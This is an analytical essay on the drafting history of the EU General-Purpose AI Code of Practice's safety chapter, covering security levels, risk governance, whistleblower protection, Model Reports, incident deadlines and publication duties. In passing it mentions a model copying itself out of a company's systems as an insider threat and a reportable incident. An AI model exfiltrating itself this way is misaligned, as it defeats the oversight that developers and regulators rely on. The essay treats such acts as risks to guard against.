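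The chairs had good reasons not to demand complete protection. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Even SL4 would require companies to isolate their weights, use specialised hardware and work more slowly. The experts disagreed about whether this would be worthwhile. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

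Later work suggests that strong protection is possible but demanding. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links. The drawbacks would include limited connectivity and fixed software. A company would need to plan such a facility long before it had a model that required one, which is another reason the Code should have kept an explicit trigger for SL4.

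Like model weights, the techniques that make models better are worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's approach to these techniques in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A spy might learn one from a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limits on data transfer offer little protection. Against the most capable states, a company might need isolated offices, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years and require government support.

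The second and third drafts covered algorithmic insights, but Commitment 6 does not mention them. The narrower scope follows Article 55, which requires cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It also spares companies some of the most intrusive measures. But a state with enough computing power could use stolen insights to train a comparable model without stealing the weights.

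## Responsibility for risk inside companies and protection of whistleblowers

The security rules treat a company's staff partly as a threat because an employee can leak a model, but Commitment 8 relies on the same people to manage systemic risks and to object when a decision looks dangerous. The first draft had a short measure on who is responsible for risk and another on how companies should treat whistleblowers. By July 2025 the chairs had expanded the responsibility measure to more than a page and reduced whistleblower protection to two items in a list of examples.

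### Who is responsible for risk

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked companies to assign responsibility and resources for systemic risk to their executives and boards, for example by setting up a risk committee. It didn't describe what the executives or the board should do. The working group on governance, which Marietje Schaake chaired, asked participants whether the rule should vary with a company's size and whether it needed more examples.

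Because some participants wanted stronger oversight, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* distinguished between people whose work creates risk, people who support and oversee risk management, and people who independently check that it is adequate. The performance indicators it suggested for a larger company included a chief risk officer with a well-staffed team, a board committee for systemic risk, and internal auditors who report directly to that committee.

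Other participants found this too prescriptive, partly because they had read the indicators as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended. Many also asked which existing standards they could use to show compliance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out a general duty and two ways to meet it. A company could follow one of four outside documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or adopt a structure described in the draft itself.

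In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept their own structure and removed the four documents. Measure 8.1 defines four responsibilities and describes who would normally hold each:

- **Oversight:** a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and product development manage the risks that their work creates, with help from the managers below them.
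- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive who does not run research, product development or similar work supports and monitors the company's risk management, including by conducting risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, tells the board whether the company's measures are adequate.

The Code presumes that a company with this structure complies with Measure 8.1 if the structure suits the risks of its models. A company may use a different structure, but it must still define all four responsibilities and describe in its Framework who holds them. Small and medium-sized companies can give the oversight role mainly to one board member, and their boards can review the risk measures periodically instead of appointing a head of audit.

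### The three lines of defence

The structure comes from the three lines of defence, a model that banks and other companies have used for decades. In a bank, the staff who make loans are the first line, because they take the risk and should manage it. The second line is a separate risk department, which sets limits on lending and challenges decisions that exceed them. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the lenders and the risk department are doing their jobs. The board supervises all three. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, revised the model in July 2020 and renamed it the Three Lines Model.

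Separating the roles is meant to keep people from judging risks that they profit from taking. A company that has to name a person for each role may also discover that nobody was filling one of them.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, adapted the model to AI developers in 2022. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), guidance for AI companies, summarises his proposal, which closely resembles Measure 8.1.

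| Role | Schuett's proposal | Final Measure 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Research team, under the head of research | Ownership, by executives such as the head of research or product |
| Second line | Risk team, under a chief risk officer; can include legal, safety and security staff | Support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer |
| Third line | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive; can include an ethics board | Assurance, by a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee |
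| Board | Receives reports from the second and third lines | Oversight, by a committee or another independent body |

The drafts show the influence of the three-lines model. The second cites the IIA's version, and the third names it as one way to comply. Schuett's influence is only plausible. The drafts don't cite him, and the chairs could have taken the same job titles from the IIA or from banking. But he had worked at GovAI with Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, and they had co-written a 2023 survey of experts on how leading AI companies should manage safety.

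Two differences from Schuett's proposal could weaken the final text. In his version, the second line reports to the board or its risk committee, so a chief risk officer who loses an argument with the chief executive can take it to the directors. Measure 8.1 keeps the risk officer out of research and product development but doesn't require direct access to the board. The chairs also dropped a sentence from the third draft that made internal auditors organisationally independent of the executives. Auditors are less likely to report bad news when the people they audit control their budget and careers.

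A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a risk officer whom the research leaders can ignore. Measure 8.2 offers some protection by requiring boards and executives to ensure that people with responsibility for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power, though it sets no amounts.

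The separation of roles would still require some companies to change how they work or justify not changing. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, the person who oversees its safety policy. If a chief science officer leads research, this arrangement probably doesn't fit Measure 8.1, which bars the person who supports and monitors risk management from also running research. A company could give the monitoring to another executive, or argue that a leading scientist understands the risks better than an outsider would. That argument has some merit in a young field, but accepting it would mean losing the protection that the three lines are supposed to provide.

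### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

Measure 8.1 is detailed, but companies could still disagree about what it requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The official record credits the report to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office, and names no individual authors.

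The report interprets the three measures using the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality limits how much the Code can demand of a company, and *effet utile* favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect. The report compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

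*Effet utile*, the principle that a measure should be read so that it has practical effect, could be useful against purely formal compliance. For example, a company might appoint a risk officer who learns about a release only after the decision. That officer can't monitor anything, so the principle would require the company to involve the officer earlier. Proportionality could support the company if it were small and its model barely within scope.

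The checklist probably isn't binding. Signatories agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance, and a report built around a research question may not count as guidance. But a company that ignores advice from the regulator's own department will find it harder to argue that its arrangements were appropriate. The report appeared more than a year after the first companies signed, so many had already written their Frameworks without it.

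### How the whistleblower commitment became two examples

The report gives less attention to Measure 8.3, on risk culture, which now contains everything the safety chapter requires or suggests about whistleblowers.

| Text | What companies were to do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Set up reporting channels, protect whistleblowers and tell employees about any AI Office mailbox for complaints | Measure 19 |
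| Second draft | Provide the channels and protections that EU whistleblower law requires | Commitment 18 |
| Third draft | Not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, and remind workers each year of any AI Office mailbox | Commitment II.13 |
| Final text | Tell workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Two of seven examples in Measure 8.3 |

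The chairs based the first two versions on Article 87 of the AI Act. That article applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, to reports of infringements of the Act, and adds no rules of its own. In November 2024 the chairs asked participants which parts of the Directive to highlight, and whether further measures might help companies assess and mitigate systemic risk.

Various kinds of participants asked for the Code to restate the Directive's most important duties, so the second draft summarised them and added six possible indicators. These included an anonymous channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk and a record of how quickly the company responded to complaints. The draft would have let the AI Office request evidence that a company had a whistleblower policy and had told its staff about it.

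Participants objected to the summary on legal grounds, warning that if the Code restated the Directive in different words, companies might not know which version to follow. The chairs did not identify these participants in their note on the third draft, so the note gives no basis for attributing the objection to the large developers. Several small companies and civil society organisations still wanted the Code to mention the Directive.

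The chairs moved the summary to a proposed recital and wrote a new commitment, a duty not to retaliate that they called "modest". They gave it a different legal basis, Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, because workers who can safely report a risk help to mitigate it. They were also responding to a complaint that the Directive did not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees.

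The third draft's new promise protected workers who reported systemic risks, whether or not anyone had broken a rule, whereas the Directive protects people who report breaches of the law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for something similar in June 2024, in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter four months before he began work on the Code, so it may have influenced the third draft, but the chairs gave only the 50-employee gap as their reason for the promise.

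The final text has no explanatory notes, and the chairs' statement on it, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, mentions legal constraints only in general terms. A lack of legal basis probably does not explain the last change, because Commitment 8 rests on Article 55(1), the same provision on which the chairs based their separate commitment in March. The chairs may have merged two related subjects while reducing sixteen commitments to ten. Someone may also have asked them to soften the promise, but there is no published record of such a request.

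### What the examples require

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a "reasoned and balanced" way. It lists seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture, including leaders who explain the Framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use. The list ends with the annual notice and the promise not to retaliate.

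The management structure suggested in Measure 8.1 is only an example, but a company that rejects it must still define the four responsibilities. Non-retaliation is also only an example, and a company that rejects it is left with just the duty to promote a healthy risk culture, which does not mention whistleblowers. The company could punish an employee for reporting a risk and still cite good survey results and a busy internal hotline as evidence of a healthy culture. The AI Office could reply that the safety chapter calls for a purposive reading and that sacking someone for reporting a risk quickly damages a risk culture. It would probably be right, but it would have to argue about the company's culture as a whole instead of pointing to a broken promise not to retaliate.

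The final example, however, is wider in scope than the third draft. It covers "any person" who acquired the information through work for the company, which should include contractors. It also lists forms of retaliation, such as demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and a hostile work environment. But the person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, a condition missing from the third draft.

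The example may even cover people who go public, because it refers to anyone "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. The wording is poor, but people don't normally publish information to an authority, so "publishing" could mean disclosure to the public. A company would probably prefer the narrower reading, which covers only disclosures to authorities.

The annual notice to workers became less useful in the final Code. Under the third draft, it would have included instructions for contacting the AI Office, if the Office had a mailbox for workers. The final Code's example is a notice about the company's own whistleblower policy, which might encourage staff to keep their complaints inside the company. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool for confidential reports, which the notice could now mention.

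### What the Directive still protects

None of these changes reduced anyone's rights under EU law. A recital in the final text confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the Directive. The Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but the duties for general-purpose models began a year earlier. During that year, someone who reported a breach of those duties could rely on the Directive only if the report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

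The Directive gives a whistleblower much more than the Code ever offered:

- **People covered:** it protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, trainees, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower.
- **Reports covered:** the person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even if it turns out to be mistaken.
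- **Where to report:** people can go straight to an authority without telling their employer first. Reports to EU bodies, which include the AI Office, qualify.
- **Proof:** if a whistleblower suffers a disadvantage at work, the courts presume that it was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise.
- **Contracts:** a confidentiality agreement cannot remove these rights.

Companies with 50 or more workers must also run internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The 50-worker threshold applies only to this duty. Employees of smaller companies have the same protection against retaliation as employees of larger ones, so the participants who said that the Directive did not apply to smaller companies, and the chairs who tried to fill that gap, overstated the problem.

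The more serious gap is geographical, because member states apply the Directive through their own employment laws and courts, and many of the people who build and test the most advanced models work in California or London. A researcher in San Francisco with an American contract would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, so it does not cover reports to the AI Office.

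The Directive also does not protect people who report dangers that break no rule. Article 55 narrows this gap by giving providers a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An engineer who believes that a company has ignored a serious danger can often reasonably suspect a breach. That suspicion is harder to justify if the company has assessed the danger properly and accepted a level of risk that the engineer considers reckless.

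### Whether the softer clause matters

A few invented cases show where the three sources of protection overlap. In each, the company has signed the Code and dismisses the person afterwards.

| Case | Directive | Third draft | Final example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee in Paris tells the AI Office that a Model Report omitted a failed test | Protected | Covered | Covered |
| An employee in San Francisco makes the same report | Probably no effective remedy | Covered | Covered |
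| A contractor in Paris makes the same report | Protected | Doubtful, since it covered "any worker" | Covered |
| An employee in Paris tells the AI Office about a danger that clearly breaks no rule | Not protected | Covered | Covered |
| An employee in Paris goes straight to the press | Protected only in special cases, such as imminent danger to the public | Not covered | Unclear |

The softer wording matters little to the employee and the contractor in Paris who report the omitted test, because they can go to court under national law, where the company bears the burden of proof. Neither the third draft nor the final text would give them a comparable right, and the AI Office cannot order the company to take someone back.

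The change matters most for the employee in San Francisco. Under the third draft, the dismissal would have broken a specific commitment, and the AI Office could have demanded that the company explain it. Under the final text, the company can argue that it was given only an example, not an obligation. Neither version would have got the employee the job back, but the third draft's clearer commitment would have made the dismissal riskier for the company and might have discouraged it.

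The AI Office also needs these reports more than many regulators do, because signatories run most of their own tests. If a company leaves out an embarrassing result, its own staff are the most likely to know. A firm promise not to punish them for reporting it would have placed almost no burden on an honest company. Trade secrets are a weak objection to such a promise, because the third draft covered only disclosures to authorities.

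The chairs could have kept both the wider wording of the final example and the binding form of the March commitment. The AI Office can partly make up for this with guidance that treats retaliation against someone who reports a systemic risk, wherever that person works, as strong evidence that a signatory has failed to meet Measure 8.3.

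## Reporting to the regulator and to the public

The AI Office can notice that a company has left out a bad test result only if it knows what the company should have reported. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the chairs made most of the duties to inform the AI Office much more detailed. They also changed an unconditional commitment to publish safety documents into one that applies only when publication is necessary.

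### Performance indicators, planned and then dropped

The chairs originally planned to attach key performance indicators (KPIs) to the Code's measures so that the AI Office could check whether a company had carried out those measures. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they placed KPIs at the lowest level of the text, below measures and sub-measures, and said the missing ones were due to a lack of time. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained dozens of example KPIs, which the chairs described as preliminary.

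KPI 5.2.1, for example, was the percentage of a model's systemic risks for which the Model Report compared the risk with and without safeguards. The target was 100%. A company that made the comparison for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control but not for CBRN weapons would have scored 75%. The AI Office could have asked why the company had not shown how dangerous the model was without safeguards in that area.

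KPI 6.4.1 was the percentage of evaluations for the highest risk tier that a company repeated every six months, also with a target of 100%. A company that repeated 34 of 40 such evaluations would have scored 85%. The AI Office could have tracked that score over time and compared it across companies.

Neither indicator measured safety. A company with ten easy tests could have scored 100% by repeating them all, and one that had skipped six of its 40 demanding tests could have raised its score by deleting those six. But even a regulator with few technical staff could easily have spotted low scores.

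The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", and the chairs told participants not to expect any KPIs in the final Code. They gave no general reason, but said elsewhere that some participants had mistaken the governance KPIs for mandatory requirements.

The sharper reporting duties replaced only one of these two indicators. Under the final Code, a company's Model Report must include a comparison of the systemic risks when safeguards are in place and when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, which is close to what KPI 5.2.1 would have measured. Nothing replaced KPI 6.4.1. A company doesn't have to repeat any part of an assessment that is still appropriate, or report what share of its tests it has repeated.

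### When the AI Office gets the Model Report

The first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office their safety reports before making the decisions that the reports supported, and to send the same documents they used internally. The chairs dropped both requirements in the second draft. They explained that they made reports due at the time of release because providers feared that sending one earlier might look like applying for approval. They also cited warnings from some participants that sharing internal documents could lead legal departments to make staff get permission before researching a risk.

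The final text allows more delay. A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risk landscape, such as a new technique that makes training much cheaper. The interim report can omit test results, a description of the safeguards and outside evaluators' reports. The public may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives most of the evidence for the company's reasoning.

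The third draft had no such delay, and the chairs' only explanation for adding it was that it would "facilitate" releases. The delay benefits companies, since they often finish testing shortly before a launch, but there is no published evidence that they asked for it.

### What the Model Report contains

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues require a company to support its justification for release with all the evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each test. The company must also provide:

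- the principles it wants the model to follow, and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a user's first message;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow;
- an outline of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

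A test score alone doesn't show whether a model failed a hacking test because the task was too hard or because the test software crashed. The final text therefore requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The third draft's list of contents did not include these samples. Five samples would usually reveal a problem that affected most attempts, but could easily miss an occasional one. If the software crashed in 10% of attempts, the chance of seeing a crash in at least one of five samples would be about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). With 50 samples, it would be more than 99%.

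The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, and probably should whenever a model scores just below a risk tier. The company draws the samples itself, so the AI Office must trust that they are random.

### Keeping the report up to date

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, and a better test that casts doubt on the old results. If the company plans a change that requires an update, it must reassess the model and finish updating the report before releasing the change.

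Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Some participants had read the second draft as requiring this for every model, and Microsoft had objected to such frequent reports. The chairs removed the fixed interval in the third draft. As a compromise, they restored it in the final text only for each company's most capable models.

A company can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The first exception is the most questionable, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as criminals learn how to use it. The company's general duty to update the report would still apply, but only once the company had noticed the problem.

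### Less information during development

The AI Office gets less information about unfinished models than it would have under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That draft required a company to assess each new model within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that the model met, or would meet, the systemic-risk threshold. The assessment would have covered the company's forecasts of what the model could do, its plans for testing and safeguards, and any serious risks during development. If such risks arose, the company would have sent updates at certain milestones, though not within 12 weeks of its last assessment. One example was an AI model that made the company's researchers five times as productive.

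The final text has no equivalent. A company must finalise its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, but the Framework covers the company's general approach rather than one model. The company also does not have to send the AI Office its yearly assessment of whether the Framework is adequate, as the third draft would have required.

Providers probably helped bring this about. The chairs reported in March that participants, "in particular providers", thought the second draft's assessments created too much paperwork for too little safety. The chairs simplified the process in the third draft and expected to simplify it further. The providers had a reasonable point about routine paperwork, but theft and the unsupervised use of models inside a company can both cause harm before any release, so a report at release can come too late.

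The AI Office can make up some of the loss by asking companies for information. A company must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and share them on request. It must also keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The third draft had required companies to keep their documents for only 12 months after withdrawing a model.

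### How incident reporting got its deadlines

The chairs tightened the rules on serious incidents in almost every round, and few participants seem to have objected. The chairs reported "broad-based agreement" that the commitment was important and needed clearer deadlines.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a first report | None | None, but sooner for serious or continuing incidents | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
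| Near misses | Companies report them | Companies "encouraged" to report them | Known ones go in the incident report | Patterns go in the incident report, for example data on near misses |
| Minimum time for keeping records | Not specified | 12 months | 36 months | Five years |

Under the second draft, companies were also to focus on incidents that were easier to identify. Its examples covered deaths and damage to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but left out breaches of fundamental-rights law, although the Act's definition of a serious incident includes them. After several participants objected to this passage, the chairs removed it and applied the reporting deadlines to such breaches.

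For the deadlines themselves, the chairs adapted Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. They added a category for cybersecurity that Article 73 does not have. The final deadlines are:

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems | 5 days |
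| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances". They cover cases where a company has no proof but suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model played a part, even indirectly.

A recital in the final text keeps the second draft's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from a group of law firms, it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The guide compares the principle to the EU's data protection rules, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty. Those rules generally give companies 72 hours to report, which is longer than the Code's deadline for disrupted infrastructure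 but shorter than its other three.

Companies must collect information before anything goes wrong because, as the recital also explains, evidence of what a model did may be scattered across several companies' systems and may have been overwritten by the time the model's developer hears of the incident. The Commission has since published a template to make the reports more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

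### An invented cyberattack

Suppose criminals use a signatory's model to break into the network of a car-parts manufacturer on 12 February and destroy its production data. The signatory first learns of the attack on 1 March, when a security firm sends it evidence that the attackers used its model.

- **6 March:** the first report is due, five days after the company learned of its model's involvement. It covers the dates, the damage and the victim, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its role, and the company's response. The company must also state any action it recommends to the authorities.
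- **3 April and 1 May:** updates are due at least every four weeks after the first report. The company adds what it has learned about the cause, such as which prompts the attackers used and how they got around its safeguards.
- **10 May:** the company considers the incident resolved. It has closed the attackers' accounts, improved its filters and reassessed the risk of cyberattacks.
- **9 July:** the final report is due, 60 days later. It must include a full analysis of the cause and any related pattern the company has found, such as similar attacks that failed.

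The AI Office may therefore wait 130 days for the full explanation, but it should know the essentials within the first week. Under the third draft, the five days for a cybersecurity incident would have run from when the company learned of the incident, even if it did not yet know its model was involved. The final version is fairer to a company that reads about an attack in the news and has no reason to connect it with its model, but it also gives a careless company less reason to investigate. Measure 9.1 partly offsets this weaker incentive by requiring companies to look for signs of incidents in police reports, the media and research.

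The company also decides when the incident is resolved. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, but it sets no deadline for doing so. A company could therefore delay its final report by keeping an incident open, though it would have to send updates every four weeks and include new findings as they became available.

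More basically, it is unclear which breaches a company must report. The attack in this example clearly fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, because destroying data is serious harm to property. Stolen model weights might not fit until someone uses them to cause harm, because the definition does not mention cybersecurity and takes precedence over the Code. A company could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The better reading is that it must report the theft, since the Code lists stolen weights and the deadline would achieve little if it applied only after the harm. The legal threshold has already mattered in practice, since OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

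### How publication became conditional

| Text | What companies would publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Framework and safety reports | Always |
| Second draft | Framework, and Model Reports or similar documents | Always |
| Third draft | Framework, and Model Reports or summaries of them | Where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Final text | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports | "If and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks |

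In the first draft, the chairs let companies redact details whose publication would substantially increase systemic risk, as well as commercial secrets if the harm from revealing them was out of proportion to the benefit to society. The chairs asked participants how burdensome publication would be, given that many developers already released system cards with their models.

Providers replied that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In the second draft, the chairs accepted system cards as a substitute but kept the duty to publish and suggested deadlines. Under the proposed KPIs, a company would have published a new Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of releasing the model, so journalists could have checked whether it was late.

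The chairs made publication conditional in the third draft. They acknowledged that publication was "already a common practice in the industry" but said they made the change "to better align with the AI Act". Providers had made the same legal argument in the previous round. The providers' influence on the second draft is documented, because the chairs named them. They very likely influenced the condition too, though the chairs could have reached the same legal conclusion after advice from the AI Office.

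The final text is weaker still in three ways. A company can publish a summary of its Framework instead of the redacted document. Its summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but no longer has to explain why the company decided to release the model. The company can also remove any sensitive commercial information without weighing this against the benefit to society of publishing it. Companies need not publish either summary if all their models are about as safe as existing ones, or safer.

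These changes give some support to the members of the European Parliament who complained in July 2025 that public transparency measures had disappeared at the last minute. But the condition itself had been in the public draft since March.

### Arguments over publication

The companies' best argument is the legal one, that Article 55 does not require them to publish anything. The duty to mitigate systemic risks can include publication, but only when publication reduces those risks, and the final clause closely follows this reasoning. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside testing either, and the chairs still made it the default. They could have required a short public summary on similar grounds.

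The practical objections to publication are weaker. Every draft allowed companies to remove details that could help people defeat a model's filters, and details of its training that could help competitors. Cost is hardly a problem for developers that already publish system cards. A better objection is that a company writing for the public may leave out doubts that it would share with a regulator. That is a good reason to have a full document for the AI Office and a shorter one for everyone else, but it doesn't justify making the shorter one optional.

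The main argument for publication is that the AI Office cannot catch every mistake. A biologist outside government, for example, may see at once that a test of a model's laboratory skills was too easy. Small companies that build products on a model also need the information, and outsiders could use it to compare developers, which matters more now that the Code has no common indicators.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argued that safety depends on judgements as well as test results, because someone at the company decides what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She wrote that providers do not have to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. She overstates the problem for the AI Office, because signatories must describe how they decided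 to release a model and keep records of their key decisions. But she is right about the public, which has no access to those records.

The condition is also difficult to apply. A company that lets anyone download its model doesn't know who its users are, so it may have to publish a warning to reach them. A company that offers its model only through its own service can write to its customers privately and conclude that publication is unnecessary. Neither can know in advance whether an outsider would find an error in its report if it were published. The AI Office could therefore reasonably treat publication as necessary for any model that reaches a new risk tier. The Code's recital on interpretation, which puts the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks first, would support that reading.

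### What signatories had published by late 2026

The largest developers kept publishing their frameworks despite the weaker clause. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers eight companies and lists frameworks for five of them alongside the Code's relevant measures.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Framework listed in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 |
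| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Meta | No | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No | None |

The Code probably wasn't the main reason companies published their frameworks. All four signatories had a public framework, but so did Meta, which had refused to sign, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions were older than the final Code. Most of these companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish such policies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to do so, so a company covered by that law cannot rely on the EU's condition to keep its framework private.

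Signatories published more in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy and began to issue Risk Reports, and developers continued to release system cards with major models. OpenAI made a statement on the Code in July, which Daws reported, and published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The document describes how the company contains models during research, monitors those it uses internally and protects those it releases, and it has a section on responding to and disclosing incidents.

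The other signatories have published less. METR lists Mistral AI, for example, among the companies without a published safety policy. That does not show that Mistral broke the Code, because the Code requires publication only for models with systemic risk and only when it is necessary.

Even the fuller disclosures, such as system cards and risk reports, are documents that companies design for the public, and readers cannot compare them with the unredacted Model Report. If a company described a worrying test result in detail to the AI Office but in one vague sentence to the public, only the AI Office would know about the difference. The first draft would have reduced this problem.

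## How the AI Office has used the text since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel companies to answer its questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The questions that have become public show which clauses of the safety chapter the Office asked about first, and which are specific enough for it to check.

### The first requests

The AI Office headed each document "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He had found the AI Office very cooperative before these requests, which he took to mean that it now expected providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or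 complied with its three chapters in another way.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions to these companies concerned copyright, so most of them probably received none about systemic risk. Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received safety questions. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

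Virkkunen described four safety subjects to Euractiv. Each has a counterpart in the Code, but not always a clear one in the AI Act.

| Subject of the questions | Safety chapter | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing people or AI from stealing the model | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | Article 55(1)(d), cybersecurity |
| Access for outside evaluators | Appendix 3.5 before release, Measure 3.5 afterwards | Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation but doesn't mention outsiders |
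| Response to safety recommendations from outside | No specific duty to follow or answer them | At most Article 55(1)(b), mitigation |
| Monitoring how people use a released model | Measure 3.5 | Article 55(1)(b), risks from use |

The question about theft has the firmest basis. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the Code adds a minimum level of attacker that companies must defend against and a list of security measures. The AI Office can therefore ask a signatory about each measure, such as encryption or access rights. Virkkunen's mention of theft by AI also fits the chairs' decision that a model counts as an insider threat if it tries to copy itself out of a company's systems.

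Within a month of getting its powers, the AI Office used the clause on outside evaluators, which providers had opposed more strongly than any other. If a signatory skipped outside testing, the AI Office can check whether that signatory qualified for an exception.

It is more surprising that the AI Office has asked about outside recommendations, because the chairs had dropped a similar duty to report disagreements with outside assessors. The lighter reporting duty that companies won in the Code does not entitle them to withhold this information from the regulator.

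None of the published descriptions mentions risk tiers, safety margins, manipulation or whistleblowers. The Code's clauses on most of these topics rely on words such as "appropriate" or on examples. The AI Office may have avoided them because a violation would be hard to prove, or it may not have needed to ask because it already holds the signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports.

### What signing changes

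Signing the Code does not exempt a company from information requests, and the Commission's promise to presume good faith covered only the first year. The main difference between companies that signed and those that didn't is what they have to prove.

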